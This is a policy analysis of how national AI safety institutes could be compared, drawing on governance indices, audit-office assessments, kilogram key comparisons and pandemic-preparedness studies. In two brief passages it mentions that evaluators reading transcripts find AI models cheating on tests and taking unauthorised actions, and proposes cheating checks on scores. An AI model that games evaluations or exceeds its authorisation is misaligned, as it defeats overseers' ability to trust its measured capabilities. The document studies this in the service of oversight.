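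China came first in that index and the United States second. Germany scored over 60 and was in the top group in July 2025, eleven months before its government decided to found an institute. The index measures something much wider than institutes, so this isn't a flaw, but readers can't use it to compare them.

Zeng and Lu worked on this index, the safety index and the World Internet Conference assessment, so agreement among the three about a country shouldn't count as three independent findings.

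*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) scored 135 countries on safety, human rights, labour, public services and other subjects. None of its 38 indicators is for safety institutes, but an institute can count as evidence that a government is carrying out a policy, most obviously under "Safety and Security". That indicator is one of four policy indicators in one of five equally weighted dimensions, and policy makes up 60 per cent of a dimension, so a perfect score on the indicator adds 3 points to a country's total.

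The index also deducts points when a government uses AI in ways that seriously threaten rights, such as mass biometric surveillance. Britain's five dimension scores average 72.3, but its final score is 67.3. The five-point difference matches the penalty for two kinds of rights-threatening use, and is more than UK AISI could have earned under "Safety and Security".

The two rankings below have little in common.

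| Country | Body listed in the 2025 safety index | Rank in the safety index (of 40) | Rank in the responsible AI index (of 135) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | 1 | 27 |
| United Kingdom | Yes | 2 | 7 |
| China | Yes | 3 | 42 |
| South Korea | Yes | 4 | 37 |
| Japan | Yes | 5 | 24 |
| Singapore | Yes | 6 | 40 |
| Canada | Yes | 7 | 25 |
| France | Yes | 8 | 4 |
| Germany | No | 9 | 6 |
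| Argentina | Yes | 13 | 65 |
| Italy | No | 14 | 2 |
| Norway | No | 28 | 1 |
| Ireland | No | 29 | 3 |

Part of the gap comes from European law. Adams and colleagues counted the EU's AI Act and other EU rules as binding protection in each member state they assessed, and they say these rules explain much of the members' strong performance. Singapore has an institute but relies on voluntary methods, so it does well in one index and much less well in the other, though neither rank measures how competent its testers are.

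Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index rates 195 countries on how prepared their governments are to use AI. Its 2025 edition has six pillars, none of them devoted to safety institutes. Middle East AI News' *Egypt ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness* reports that Egypt, Britain, Serbia and Australia all scored a perfect 100 for "Policy Capacity", though Egypt ranked only 51st overall, with 57.5 points. Britain already had a large team testing frontier models and Australia's institute had yet to open, so "Policy Capacity" evidently doesn't measure whether a government can test a model.

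### Formal bodies and working ability

The usual criticism of readiness indices is that they reward governments for what exists on paper. Adams and colleagues tried to avoid this by looking for evidence that governments were carrying out their policies, and found it in only 55 per cent of cases. Even that may overstate what governments have done, since 70 countries had put a policy into practice by running training courses or workshops, but only 28 had set up an independent oversight body and 22 a system for monitoring results. In a foreword, Vilas Dhar, who runs a foundation that funds work on AI, warns that governments can start to treat having a policy as enough, and says an index that counted frameworks would have endorsed that illusion.

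Dhar was writing about policies, but the objection applies at least as strongly to institutes, because a government can found one by renaming an office. An index that records only whether a country has an institute would treat Singapore and France alike. Singapore gained its institute in May 2024 by designating its Digital Trust Centre, where the same capable researchers continued the same work. France already counted as having one when its evaluation centre was an agreement between two organisations.

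A government that cares about its rank can also gain points easily by founding an institute. The safety index is the most vulnerable to this, since a single announcement might move a country up several places. The World Internet Conference's rules are harder to exploit because the institute question counts for so little. For questions about implementation, its researchers also required a record of action, such as an exercise or a response to an incident, rather than just the adoption of a rule.

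Researchers can check whether a body exists in 40 or 135 countries without anyone's cooperation, but they cannot check staff time or the quality of tests that way. A yes-or-no question also helps a donor who wants to find governments that have nothing at all. It stops being useful when both countries being compared have an institute, as they do in most of the comparisons that legislators make.

At that point, researchers could ask more demanding questions, such as how many frontier models public employees tested in the past year and how many of those they received before release, rather than whether any domestic institution has published a red-team result. A function profile, which rates each task separately, would suit the answers better than a single score. But the answers would have to come from the institutes, and an institute whose government has told it to stop publishing might not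 be free to reply.

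## How have other fields compared national bodies built differently?

Other fields compared national bodies of different designs long before AI safety institutes existed. Public auditors score each of an audit office's tasks separately and never add up the scores. Measurement laboratories compare their results without considering how each laboratory is organised. In public health, researchers ranked whole countries on their readiness for an epidemic, and COVID-19 tested the ranking within months.

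### Auditors and courts

A national audit office checks how a government spends public money. Some, such as Britain's, report to parliament, while others, such as France's, are courts. In the usual court model, magistrates judge the accounts and can hold officials personally liable for unlawful payments. Counting audit reports would miss much of a court's work, just as counting model tests misses the work of an AI safety institute that funds research.

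INTOSAI, the international organisation of audit offices, has one method for assessing both parliamentary auditors and audit courts. Its *Supreme Audit Institutions Performance Measurement Framework* (2025) has 25 indicators, 22 of which apply to both. These cover an office's independence, management, staff, finances and communication, as well as three kinds of audit, with separate indicators for the standards, process and results of each. The other three indicators apply only to offices with judicial powers and cover the legal framework for judging accounts, the conduct of proceedings, and whether the office publishes and follows up its rulings.

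Assessors score each indicator from 0 to 4 by combining the scores for its two to four parts. If a part concerns a task outside the audit office's mandate, they mark it "not applicable" and leave it out. For example, if an office scores 1 and 3 on two parts of an indicator and the third doesn't apply, INTOSAI's conversion table gives it a 2. A zero for the third part would have lowered that to 1. A narrow mandate still lowers the office's score on a separate indicator, which rates the mandate itself.

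The rules also treat missing work differently from evidence that can't be shared. An office that can't produce an audit manual fails on that point, because it should have one. If the papers are too sensitive to show, the assessors can record "not applicable" instead.

INTOSAI gives no overall score because it considers some indicators more important than others, and their importance varies between audit offices and from year to year. The assessors write a report that explains the scores. The method suits an office that wants to see whether it has improved since its last assessment, but a legislator can't use it to find out which country has the best auditors.

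Audit offices that are courts have been slow to adopt the SAI PMF. The INTOSAI Journal counted 96 offices that had completed an assessment, and only 12 were courts. INTOSAI revised the indicators for judicial work in 2022. The journal's *SAI PMF a tool for all SAIs, including jurisdictional SAIs!* explains that the new indicators allow for proceedings that start in different ways, such as from an audit or an outsider's tip. Evidently, even offices of the same type differed enough to need this flexibility.

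Much of this design could work for AI safety institutes. Testing, guidance and grants could each have three indicators, for standards, process and results. An institute that makes no grants would get "not applicable" for grants. The rule on sensitive papers would keep assessors from treating the American centre's secret tests as if they had never happened, as they have to when they use the World Internet Conference's yes-or-no questions.

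Audit offices are easier to compare in this way than AI safety institutes because they have far more in common. Nearly all of them conduct audits, so most indicators for their main work apply to most of them. If assessors compared UK AISI with Canada's institute in the same way, the indicators that applied fully to both might mainly be those on management and staff, which reveal little about whether either institute could test a new model.

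INTOSAI also scores offices against international auditing standards that its members had already adopted. It warns that publishing the scores of an office that doesn't aim to follow those standards could mislead readers. AI safety institutes have no agreed standards of this kind for most of their work.

The assessors also need access, because they read samples of audit files and interview staff. An outside team usually spends one or two weeks at the office. An AI safety institute that holds developers' secrets might let a trusted partner do this, but probably not a rival government. The head of each audit office also decides whether to publish the result, so even a thorough assessment may never reach the public.

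### Ten laboratories and one kilogram

National measurement laboratories vary as much as AI safety institutes do. Some are large agencies with many other duties, and some countries divide the work among several bodies. In 1999 their directors began to sign a technical arrangement, not a treaty, to recognise one another's measurement standards and certificates. The text is *Mutual recognition of national measurement standards and of calibration and measurement certificates* (1999), from CIPM, the committee that supervises the international system of units. By January 2021 the arrangement covered 258 institutes, according to *Revised CIPM MRA documents* (2021) from BIPM, the International Bureau of Weights and Measures, which coordinates the work.

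The arrangement rests on "key comparisons", in which laboratories measure the same item or send their own standards to one place for checking. The organisers work out a reference value from the results. Each laboratory gets a "degree of equivalence", which consists of its deviation from the reference value and the uncertainty of that deviation, and its budget, staff and legal form are not scored.

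The kilogram is a good example because laboratories can now produce it in different ways. Until 2019 it was defined as the mass of a metal cylinder. It is now defined by a constant of physics, so any laboratory with a suitable experiment can produce its own. *Key comparison of kilogram realizations* (Stock, Conceição and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison of ten laboratories. Six used a Kibble balance, which weighs an object against an electromagnetic force, and one used a variant called a joule balance. The other three used spheres of very pure silicon, whose mass they calculated from the spacing of the atoms.

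Each laboratory measured the mass of one or two of its own 1 kg standards and sent them to BIPM, which weighed them all against the same reference. The organisers then took a weighted average:

reference value = Σ(xᵢ ÷ uᵢ²) ÷ Σ(1 ÷ uᵢ²)

Here xᵢ is a laboratory's result and uᵢ is its uncertainty, so a laboratory with half the uncertainty of another counts four times as much. The table gives seven of the ten results, in micrograms (billionths of a kilogram). The margin is the range that should include the true deviation about 95 per cent of the time.

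| Laboratory | Method | Deviation from the reference value | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, United States | Kibble balance | −4.3 | ±23.6 |
| PTB, Germany | Silicon sphere | −7.8 | ±24.1 |
| LNE, France | Kibble balance | +9.9 | ±72.4 |
| NMIJ, Japan | Silicon sphere | −10.7 | ±40.1 |
| NRC, Canada | Kibble balance | +20.2 | ±19.8 |
| NIM, China | Joule balance | −21.5 | ±57.2 |
| METAS, Switzerland | Kibble balance | −40.4 | ±107.5 |

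The Swiss laboratory's result was furthest from the reference value but well within its margin of error. The Canadian result was half as far away but slightly outside its margin, because the laboratory claimed much greater precision. One such result in ten is not surprising, and the whole set passed a statistical test of consistency. The American and French results differ by 14 micrograms, and the margin of error on that difference is about 78 micrograms if their errors are independent, so the comparison gives no reason to prefer one laboratory to the other.

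China's laboratory sent two standards to the comparison, and its results for them disagreed by 195 micrograms. The laboratory checked its work and found no fault, and nobody could establish the cause. The laboratory agreed to withdraw the second standard from the calculation, but Stock and colleagues still published the figure.

The American, French and Canadian AI safety institutes are closely linked, through NIST, LNE and Canada's National Research Council (NRC), to laboratories that already publish their deviations in one field.

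The arrangement works well when a country divides responsibility among several institutes. A national laboratory can share its duties with other designated institutes, but only one body per country may be responsible for each kind of measurement, according to BIPM's *Overview and implementation of the CIPM MRA* (2023). A public database lists what each institute can measure, over what range and how precisely. Other laboratories review these entries before publication, and each institute's quality system gets a full review at least every five years. France could apply the same rule to AI by making ANSSI responsible for testing hacking ability and LNE for checking test methods, and nobody would need to decide how many of their staff belong to INESIA.

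### The International Network's joint tests

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has taken some steps in this direction. Before the Paris summit of February 2025, its members ran a first joint test on the open-weight model Llama-3.1 405B. The Network said the exercise was meant to explore problems of method, not to produce new findings about the model's safety. Singapore later led joint tests in several languages, and UK AISI and US CAISI assessed Kimi K3 together in 2026.

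These tests resemble a key comparison in one way, because every institute can examine an identical copy of an open model. But when two institutes test a model together and publish one assessment, readers can't see how much their results would have differed if they had worked separately. The Network does not appear to have published a reference value for any test, or a table of each institute's deviation from one.

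The Network, whose new name is abbreviated to NAAIMES, published its first guide to good practice in July 2026. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* covers tests that software can grade, and provides part of what such a table would need. It advises evaluators to define exactly what they want to measure, choose a benchmark that fits, and check automatic grading against human judgement. Grading should be the same for every model in a comparison, but prompts and settings may differ, because a prompt that works badly with one model is a poor test of what that model can do.

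The guide is for outside evaluators in general, including the institutes. It leaves out AI agents, attacks on safeguards, studies of how much a model helps its users, and the interpretation of results. Much of UK AISI's best-known work, including its simulated attacks on company networks, is therefore outside the guide's scope. UK AISI says the Network plans to turn to agents next.

A proper key comparison of AI tests seems feasible. Several institutes could take the same open model and the same tasks, work separately, and publish their scores with margins of error. The Network's ten members would be enough, since the kilogram comparison also had only ten participants.

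The average would be a poor reference value, however. Suppose three institutes give a model the same hacking tasks and measure success rates of 48, 50 and 60 per cent. The average is about 53 per cent, and the third institute is furthest from it. A mass laboratory with the outlying result would look for a mistake. But the third institute may simply have been better at getting the model to perform, in which case 60 per cent is the best estimate of what a skilled attacker could achieve and the other two institutes have underestimated the danger. The reference value should probably be the highest score that passes a check for cheating, which would have to include reading the transcripts, as UK AISI does.

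AI also lacks a stable quantity to measure. BIPM can link its kilogram comparisons of 2019, 2021 and 2024 because its working standards barely change. A downloaded model doesn't change either, but within a year it may be far behind the frontier. An old model would still be useful for checking the institutes, because any change in the score an institute gave it would have to come from the institute's methods or from chance. This check would not show how well the institute handles the newest models, which may need longer tests and different tools.

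Such a comparison would also leave out other parts of an institute's work, such as CIFAR's grants and the political skill that helped UK AISI regain access to unreleased models. The laboratories measuring mass had months, whereas an institute may have only days to test a model before its release. The organisers could set a time limit to test speed as well, but a fast institute might then score lower than a slow and careful one.

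### A health index and COVID-19

The Global Health Security Index is closer to the AI governance indices because it scores countries rather than organisations. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the first edition in October 2019. It covered 195 countries with 140 questions in six categories, including prevention, detection and the state of the health system, according to *Impact of pre-COVID-19 epidemic preparedness on the trajectory of the pandemic*. The United States ranked first and Britain second.

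*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, from September 2020, found a correlation of 0.31 between countries' Global Health Security index scores and their COVID-19 deaths per million people. A useful index should have given a negative correlation, because well-prepared countries ought to lose fewer people. The correlation was 0.37 for the Joint External Evaluation, an assessment developed by the World Health Organization. The two assessments correlated closely with each other (0.82), but this did not mean that either could predict deaths. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* reported that most published studies reached similar conclusions.

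Later work was more favourable to the index and showed that the result depended partly on when researchers counted deaths. In *The Global Health Security Index*, Goldschmidt (2022) compared index scores with deaths per person in the major EU countries and Britain. The correlation was 0.52 early in the pandemic, had vanished by the end of 2020 and was −0.55 by July 2021. By then, countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths per person.

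It also depended on how completely each country counted its deaths. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, divided reported COVID-19 deaths by estimates of the true number. High-income countries reported about 75 per cent of their deaths and sub-Saharan Africa about 9 per cent. At those rates, a high-income country would report a death rate more than eight times that of a sub-Saharan African country even if the virus had killed the same share of people in both. Countries with higher preparedness scores tended to count deaths more completely, which made their results look worse.

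The team then used the estimated deaths and adjusted for age and national income. A 10 per cent higher score now went with a 15.7 per cent lower death rate in the first 100 days after a country's first case. Over 300 days the difference was 10.3 per cent, though the margin of error for that figure just reached zero.

This is better evidence than the early correlations, but it isn't conclusive. The death totals come from a model, and the main analysis uses the 2021 edition of the index, which its makers prepared during the pandemic. One member of the team also works for the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

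Under-reporting may have distorted the early results more than age did. *Covid-19 related excess mortality* (Madden, 2026) compared a selection of countries by excess mortality, the number of deaths above the normal level. Adjusting for age changed some countries' results significantly but hardly changed their order. Richer countries generally did better, so any study of preparedness has to separate its effect from that of wealth, as Ledesma and colleagues tried to do.

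The same counting problem could mislead anyone who judged AI safety institutes by the dangers they report. An institute that reads its transcripts carefully will find more cheating, weak safeguards and unauthorised actions than one that looks only at scores. If researchers compared institutes' budgets with the number of reported incidents, the best-funded institutes might appear to make AI more dangerous. Researchers would first need to estimate how many incidents each country misses.

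The statistical method is much harder to apply to AI safety institutes. Among 195 countries, a correlation of about 0.14 is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, but among a dozen institutes it would have to reach about 0.58. A relationship as weak as the one in the 2020 study would therefore be undetectable. A dozen institutes would also be too few to adjust for wealth or reporting.

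There has also been no AI equivalent of the pandemic, which tested every country within a few months and caused deaths that could be counted. Even if one came, the harm in each country might be a poor measure of its institute, because people in many countries use the same few models. If UK AISI persuades an American developer to repair a safeguard, users in Brazil benefit as much as users in Britain, so comparing harm by country would not show the British institute's contribution.

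## Must comparison stay within one type?

A dozen institutes are also too few to test statistically whether the same budget or staff number indicates the same level of capacity in every type of institute. Researchers who compare attitudes across countries have worked for decades on whether indicators mean the same thing in different groups. They call this condition measurement equivalence, and a comparison is fair when it holds.

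### When does the same figure mean the same thing?

A simple equation expresses the condition:

x = a + b·c + error

Here x is the indicator, such as headcount, and c is capacity. The value of the indicator at zero capacity is a, for example the number of managers in post before any tester arrives. The амount the indicator rises with each extra unit of capacity is b. The error covers everything else, such as posts that happen to be empty on the day of the count. Headcounts show which type of institute has more capacity only if a and b are the same in each type.

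The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an institute's capacity is the number of thorough assessments of frontier models it could deliver in a year. An in-house evaluator has 30 managers and support staff and needs five more employees for each assessment. A coordination network has a secretariat of five and needs only one more employee per assessment, because its member agencies supply the testers.

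| | In-house evaluator | Coordination network |
|---|---|---|
| Staff before any assessments (a) | 30 | 5 |
| Extra staff per assessment (b) | 5 | 1 |
| Headcount (x) | 80 | 20 |
| Capacity, (x − a) ÷ b | 10 assessments | 15 assessments |

The network has a quarter of the evaluator's staff but 50 per cent more capacity, so ranking them by headcount would put them in the wrong order.

Equivalence can also be partial. Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023) explain in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* that if only b is the same in every group, researchers can compare how the underlying quantity varies with other things, but not its average level. Suppose b were five employees per assessment for both types, but the evaluator still started from 30 employees and the network from 5. Ten new employees would then mean two more assessments at either, but a headcount of 50 would mean four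 assessments at the evaluator and nine at the network. For a research-funding programme, headcount fails the more basic requirement of measuring the same thing at all, because the people who do the programme's research are not on its payroll.

The equation treats an indicator as a sign of capacity, much as a survey answer is a sign of an attitude, but staff and money help to create capacity. In a dispute over a similar distinction in surveys of cultural values, Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, criticised an earlier paper for claiming that survey answers make up a value rather than reflect it, and that failed tests of equivalence matter little. For AI safety institutes, the problem is much the same whether indicators reflect capacity or create it. If staff create capacity, a researcher has to know how much each extra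 employee adds. In the example, each one adds a fifth of an assessment at the evaluator and a whole assessment at the network.

Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023) replied in *Against the Mainstream* that equivalence can appear to fail in these tests for purely arithmetical reasons when groups have very different averages on a scale with fixed ends. This objection doesn't apply to headcounts and budgets, which have no upper limit. It could matter for tiers and for scores from 0 to 4, because scores can vary little within a group whose members nearly all get the top mark.

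### Too few institutes for a test

Researchers can't work out a and b from one indicator, because c is unknown, so they use several indicators and study how they vary together within each group. With three indicators, the standard model has nine unknown numbers for each type (three values of a, three of b and three sizes of error), or 36 for all four types. Even if all 11 institutes in the four types published their headcount, budget and number of tests, researchers would have only 33 figures.

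Three of the institutes are evaluators, three are standards and measurement bodies, four are coordination networks and one, Canada's, is a research-funding programme. A single institute can't show any pattern. With two institutes, any two indicators that differ between them would appear perfectly related, because a straight line always fits two points. Groups of three or four are only slightly more informative.

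Psychologists and health researchers work with much larger groups. *Measurement invariance of the inventory of Callous‑Unemotional traits in different age groups*, a German study of young people, cites a minimum of 200 cases per group. At that minimum, four types would need 800 institutes, about four times the number of countries. *Measurement equivalence of child feeding and eating measures* cites simulations in which a model of this kind needed 190 cases with three or four indicators, or 90 with six or eight. Counting each institute as a new case each year would add little information, since UK AISI in 2026 is largely the same organisation as in 2025.

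Newer methods do not require a and b to match exactly across groups. One assumes small differences, and Leitgöb and colleagues report that it works well when there are many groups and the differences cancel out. But the institutes form few groups, and the differences between these groups are large and systematic.

Another approach, partial equivalence, seems more promising. Some statisticians accept a comparison if at least two indicators work the same way in every group, although studies differ on whether two are enough. For institutes, the best indicators describe the work itself. They might include the hours that public employees spend testing frontier models and an institute's score in an exercise that several institutes ran separately.

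Survey researchers also ask people how they understood a question before relying on the answers. With 11 institutes, this would take little work. A researcher could ask each one whom it counts as technical staff, and whether that includes borrowed officials, contractors and grantees. The replies would reveal the worst mismatches, though they wouldn't prove that the staff counts are equivalent. Beyond that, researchers have to justify their choice of what to compare by argument.

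### One yardstick for every institute

One argument for comparing all the institutes together is that their countries face similar risks. People in Britain, Canada and Germany use many of the same models, and a model that helps someone attack a hospital is dangerous whatever type of institute the government has founded. If outsiders compared institutes only within types, a government that chose a type without testers would not have to explain why it had none. States that pledge to be able to test frontier models also need a common definition of that ability.

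Political science offers some support for this view. *Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier, 2001) notes that many scholars of democracy deliberately apply one minimal definition to every country. These scholars know that the same formal procedures can mean different things in different places, but think the procedures important enough to record everywhere. It is similarly important to record, for every country, whether any public employee tested a frontier model before its release last year, even if such testing can mean different things in different places.

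Researchers can also adjust a shared indicator for local conditions. Adcock and Collier describe a study of public spending on people outside the labour force. Public health spending in the United States went largely to such people, while in other countries it went to everyone, so the researchers scaled down the other countries' health figures.

Budgets could be corrected for pay in the same way. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) lists base pay for senior technical staff of $52,000 to $109,000 at the EU AI Office and $126,000 to $175,000 at UK AISI. At the midpoints of these ranges, $10 million would cover the salaries of about 124 people at the EU AI Office and 66 at UK AISI. Correcting for pay would therefore nearly double the value of the EU AI Office's budget relative to UK AISI's. But the paper calls competitive pay a major barrier to recruitment, so the posts might stay empty or go to less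 experienced people, and a correction that ignored this could make the comparison worse.

A single score for each country has a further weakness, because it depends on how much each task counts. The scores out of ten in this table are invented:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | 9 | 4 |
| Standards | 3 | 8 |
| Funding research | 3 | 6 |
| Overall, if each task counts equally | 5.0 | 6.0 |
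| Overall, if testing counts for 60 per cent and the others for 20 per cent each | 6.6 | 5.2 |

Country B leads if testing, standards and funding are weighted equally, and Country A leads if testing gets 60 per cent of the weight. If standards and funding split the rest equally, the order reverses when testing's weight passes 44 per cent. Better data wouldn't settle the right weight, because it depends on how much the person making the index values testing.

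Such choices have large effects. *Are we ready for AI?* (Levy Yeyati, 2025) compared seven indices of countries' AI readiness or governance and found an average correlation of only 0.33 between them. Estonia came 5th in the International Monetary Fund's index and 32nd in one by the media company Tortoise. India's best and worst ranks were 61 places apart, while those of the United States were only four apart. Part of the disagreement may arise because the indices cover different countries and years.

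Levy Yeyati also warns that governments "invest for the index", for example by setting up showcase institutions. The paper's alternative is a common core for every country, with separate modules for different priorities. For AI safety institutes, the core could be a few plain facts about each state, such as whether it has tested an unreleased model.

### Comparing like with like

The classic argument for staying within a type comes from Sartori's *Concept Misformation in Comparative Politics* (1970), which holds that two things are comparable if they belong to the same class. They must share an attribute before anyone can ask which has more of it. Sartori warned against "conceptual stretching", or applying a term to more cases by making it vaguer. The Seoul definition of an institute is a good example, because its "and/or" means it covers bodies that have no task in common.

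A concept can cover more cases without becoming vague if researchers openly remove some of its attributes. Mair (2008) describes this as making a concept lighter so that it can travel farther. In an example Sartori borrows from the study of government, "civil service" fits only societies with a modern state, "administration" fits more of them, and "staff" fits nearly all. Researchers could similarly broaden "in-house evaluator" to "AI safety institute" and then to "public body that works on AI risk". The last term would also cover the EU AI Office, but the cost of a test can be compared only among bodies that test, and so broad a category leaves little to compare except whether a body exists, who runs it and who pays for it.

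Adcock and Collier add that the same score can mean different things in different contexts, so researchers may need different indicators to measure the same thing. One study of political participation counted party membership in four countries but campaign work in the United States, where party membership has a different meaning. Similarly, a researcher might count testers at UK AISI, and in Canada count the months of grant-funded work that the government could direct to testing. Adcock and Collier recommend such indicators as a way to compare across contexts, so their paper supports using different indicators for each type and gives little reason to stop comparing types.

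Comparing only within types would also rule out most of the comparisons people want. Eleven institutes make 55 possible pairs, and in only 12 are both institutes of the same type. Legislators most often compare Britain and the United States, whose institutes are of different types.

Hybrid institutes are also hard to classify. Sartori required classes that don't overlap and leave nothing out. Assigning institutes by the largest share of their spending prevents overlap but ignores the rest of their work, and the EU AI Office still fits nowhere. Sartori's *Comparing and Miscomparing* (1991) later used the term "cat-dogs" for groupings that do not really exist as a class. The group of standards and measurement bodies comes close, because it puts US CAISI, which now mainly tests models, with a Japanese institute that in 2024 had ruled out doing its own research.

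A government could also pick the type that makes its institute look best. Suppose an institute has 12 testers and 15 people who write guidance. It would come last among evaluators with 40 and 100 testers but first among standards bodies with six and ten writers, so its government would naturally call it a standards body. Outsiders could check such a claim against an institute's spending on each task, but the institutes don't publish those figures.

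Institutes of the same type are not necessarily equivalent. An evaluator that tests only public models doesn't need staff to negotiate early access or guard unreleased models, so it can have fewer staff than UK AISI but the same capacity to test public models.

### Rating each task separately

According to AcaWiki's summary of Sartori's 1991 article *Comparing and Miscomparing*, scholars should ask of any two things, "comparable in what respect?" A function profile compares countries task by task, counting whichever body does each task. For instance, NIST and Britain's AI Standards Hub would both appear under standards, and a cybersecurity agency's testers would appear under testing. This still meets Sartori's requirement that the things compared share a class, because the class can be a task rather than a kind of organisation.

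Adcock and Collier give the example of scholars who called the United States slow to develop a welfare state because it lacked the programmes that Europe had. The sociologist Theda Skocpol objected that this overlooked American support for veterans and for mothers and children. Someone who looks for a country's testers only in its AI safety institute could likewise miss testers who work elsewhere.

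Overall levels may also hide real differences between countries. The World Internet Conference assessment found that countries with similar overall readiness still differed in areas such as safety research, benchmarks and independent verification.

The main drawback is having to gather evidence on many agencies. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of how the United States, China and France turn resources into AI capability, treats a capacity as unresolved when evidence is missing. That is better than treating it as absent, but a profile that follows the same rule may have gaps where governments are most secretive.

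The same task can also mean different things at different institutes. One institute's "test" may take two days and another's two months. Similarly, Levy Yeyati found that the parts of six readiness indices that measure innovation and research had an average correlation of 0.58. They correlated more closely than the full indices did, but still differed a good deal even though they should be measuring the same subject.

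A profile gives no single rank, but two countries can sometimes be compared without one. If one country does at least as well as the other on every task and better on one, no weighting of the tasks can rank it lower. If each country leads on a different task, as in the invented example, the order depends on which tasks the reader values more. A minister who wants a league table may still add up the ratings.

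### Should the unit be the institute or the state?

Suppose one country has 60 testers, all in its institute, and another has 10 in its institute, 30 in a cybersecurity agency and 25 in a defence laboratory. The first country's institute has six times as many testers as the second's, but the second country has more in total, with 65. The second country's government might still struggle to get all 65 to work on one model in the same week.

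Comparisons should be between institutes when the question is about management, such as whether an institute spends its money well or needs a larger budget, and between states when the question is about what a country can do.

Sometimes the useful unit of comparison is larger than a country. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* proposes that a single institute for the continent work with national regulators, universities and local task teams. Suppose it employed 30 testers for the African Union's 55 members. Crediting all 30 to each country would bring the total to 1,650. Dividing them equally would give each country about half a tester, which is too low because every member could read the same report. But the testers' time is limited, so a country also needs to know whether it can ask for a test. It would be clearer to list a shared institute separately and record what each member can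 request from it. The same applies to the EU AI Office, which works alongside the French and German institutes.

### Britain and the United States, task by task

The profile below covers the two states as of late 2026. Its ratings adapt a distinction in *Who Can Change Course?* between formal arrangements, documented operation and traceable outcomes. "Arrangement" means that a mandate, budget or agreement exists. "Operation" means there is public evidence of work, and "outcome" means there is public evidence that others have used that work. "Unresolved" means the evidence is too thin to judge.

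| Task | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models before release | Operation: UK AISI, under voluntary agreements that the White House disrupted in September 2026 | Operation: US CAISI, under agreements with five developers, plus classified work led by the NSA |
| Testing released models | Operation: UK AISI, including GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Operation: US CAISI, including the same two models |
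| Test methods and guidance | Outcome: other national institutes use UK AISI's Inspect software | Outcome: Japan matched its AI guidelines for business to NIST's risk framework |
| Formal standards | Arrangement: the AI Standards Hub leads | Arrangement: NIST leads, and US CAISI supports industry's work |
| Paying for outside research | Operation: £27 million for 60 alignment projects, partly from private donors | Unresolved: a researcher would have to check grants across the federal government |

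The ratings show no difference between Britain and the United States on any task where both are rated. The United States has no rating for research funding, but that alone does not put Britain ahead.

The profile does show which facts to look for next. Comparing the number of models tested is little help because the American total is unknown. The most direct comparison available is between the two institutes' evaluations of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. A researcher could examine which tasks each institute used, how many attempts it allowed and how well it explained its uncertainty. Unless the tasks were the same, a difference in the models' scores wouldn't show which institute was better at testing.

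If the unit of comparison were the institute instead of the state, the American rating for methods and guidance would fall from "outcome" to "operation", because NIST published the risk framework before US CAISI existed. The table would also no longer include the NSA or Britain's AI Standards Hub.

### Which comparison for which decision?

A legislature funds a particular body, so the institute is the natural unit for setting a budget. The best starting point is the cost of the institute's tasks. Similar institutes are useful for checking details, such as pay or the number of people needed for a test. Comparison within a type works best here, because evaluators buy much the same things. A hybrid such as US CAISI has to be compared with a different body for each task. The legislature should also ask which other agencies already do the work, or it may pay for the same testers twice.

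A donor planning an aid programme needs a function profile of the state or region. The World Internet Conference group found that its three lower-middle- or low-income countries had about the same overall readiness as its eight upper-middle-income countries, but were weaker in technical safety and evaluation, and in accountability. Three countries are too few for a general conclusion, but a donor who saw only the overall scores could offer both groups the same help. A profile would also help a donor decide between small national teams and a shared institute like the one proposed for Africa. A shared institute might hire specialists that no single member could afford, while national teams would know more about local languages and services.

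To check whether states have kept a pledge, governments need a measure that applies to every type of institute. It should assess performance, because a state can meet a staffing target by relabelling officials and a promise to found an institute by announcing one. An exercise like the measurement laboratories' key comparisons would test this, as long as each state could use whichever agencies it chose. With a pass mark, governments would not have to decide how to weight testing, standards and grants in a single score.

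Such an exercise wouldn't show whether a state could test a model before its release. The pledge would need a separate condition for that, perhaps a developer's dated confirmation that it had given the government access. The governments would also have to decide whether a state may rely on an ally's testers, because a state that did so could pass one year and fail the next if the ally withdrew its help.
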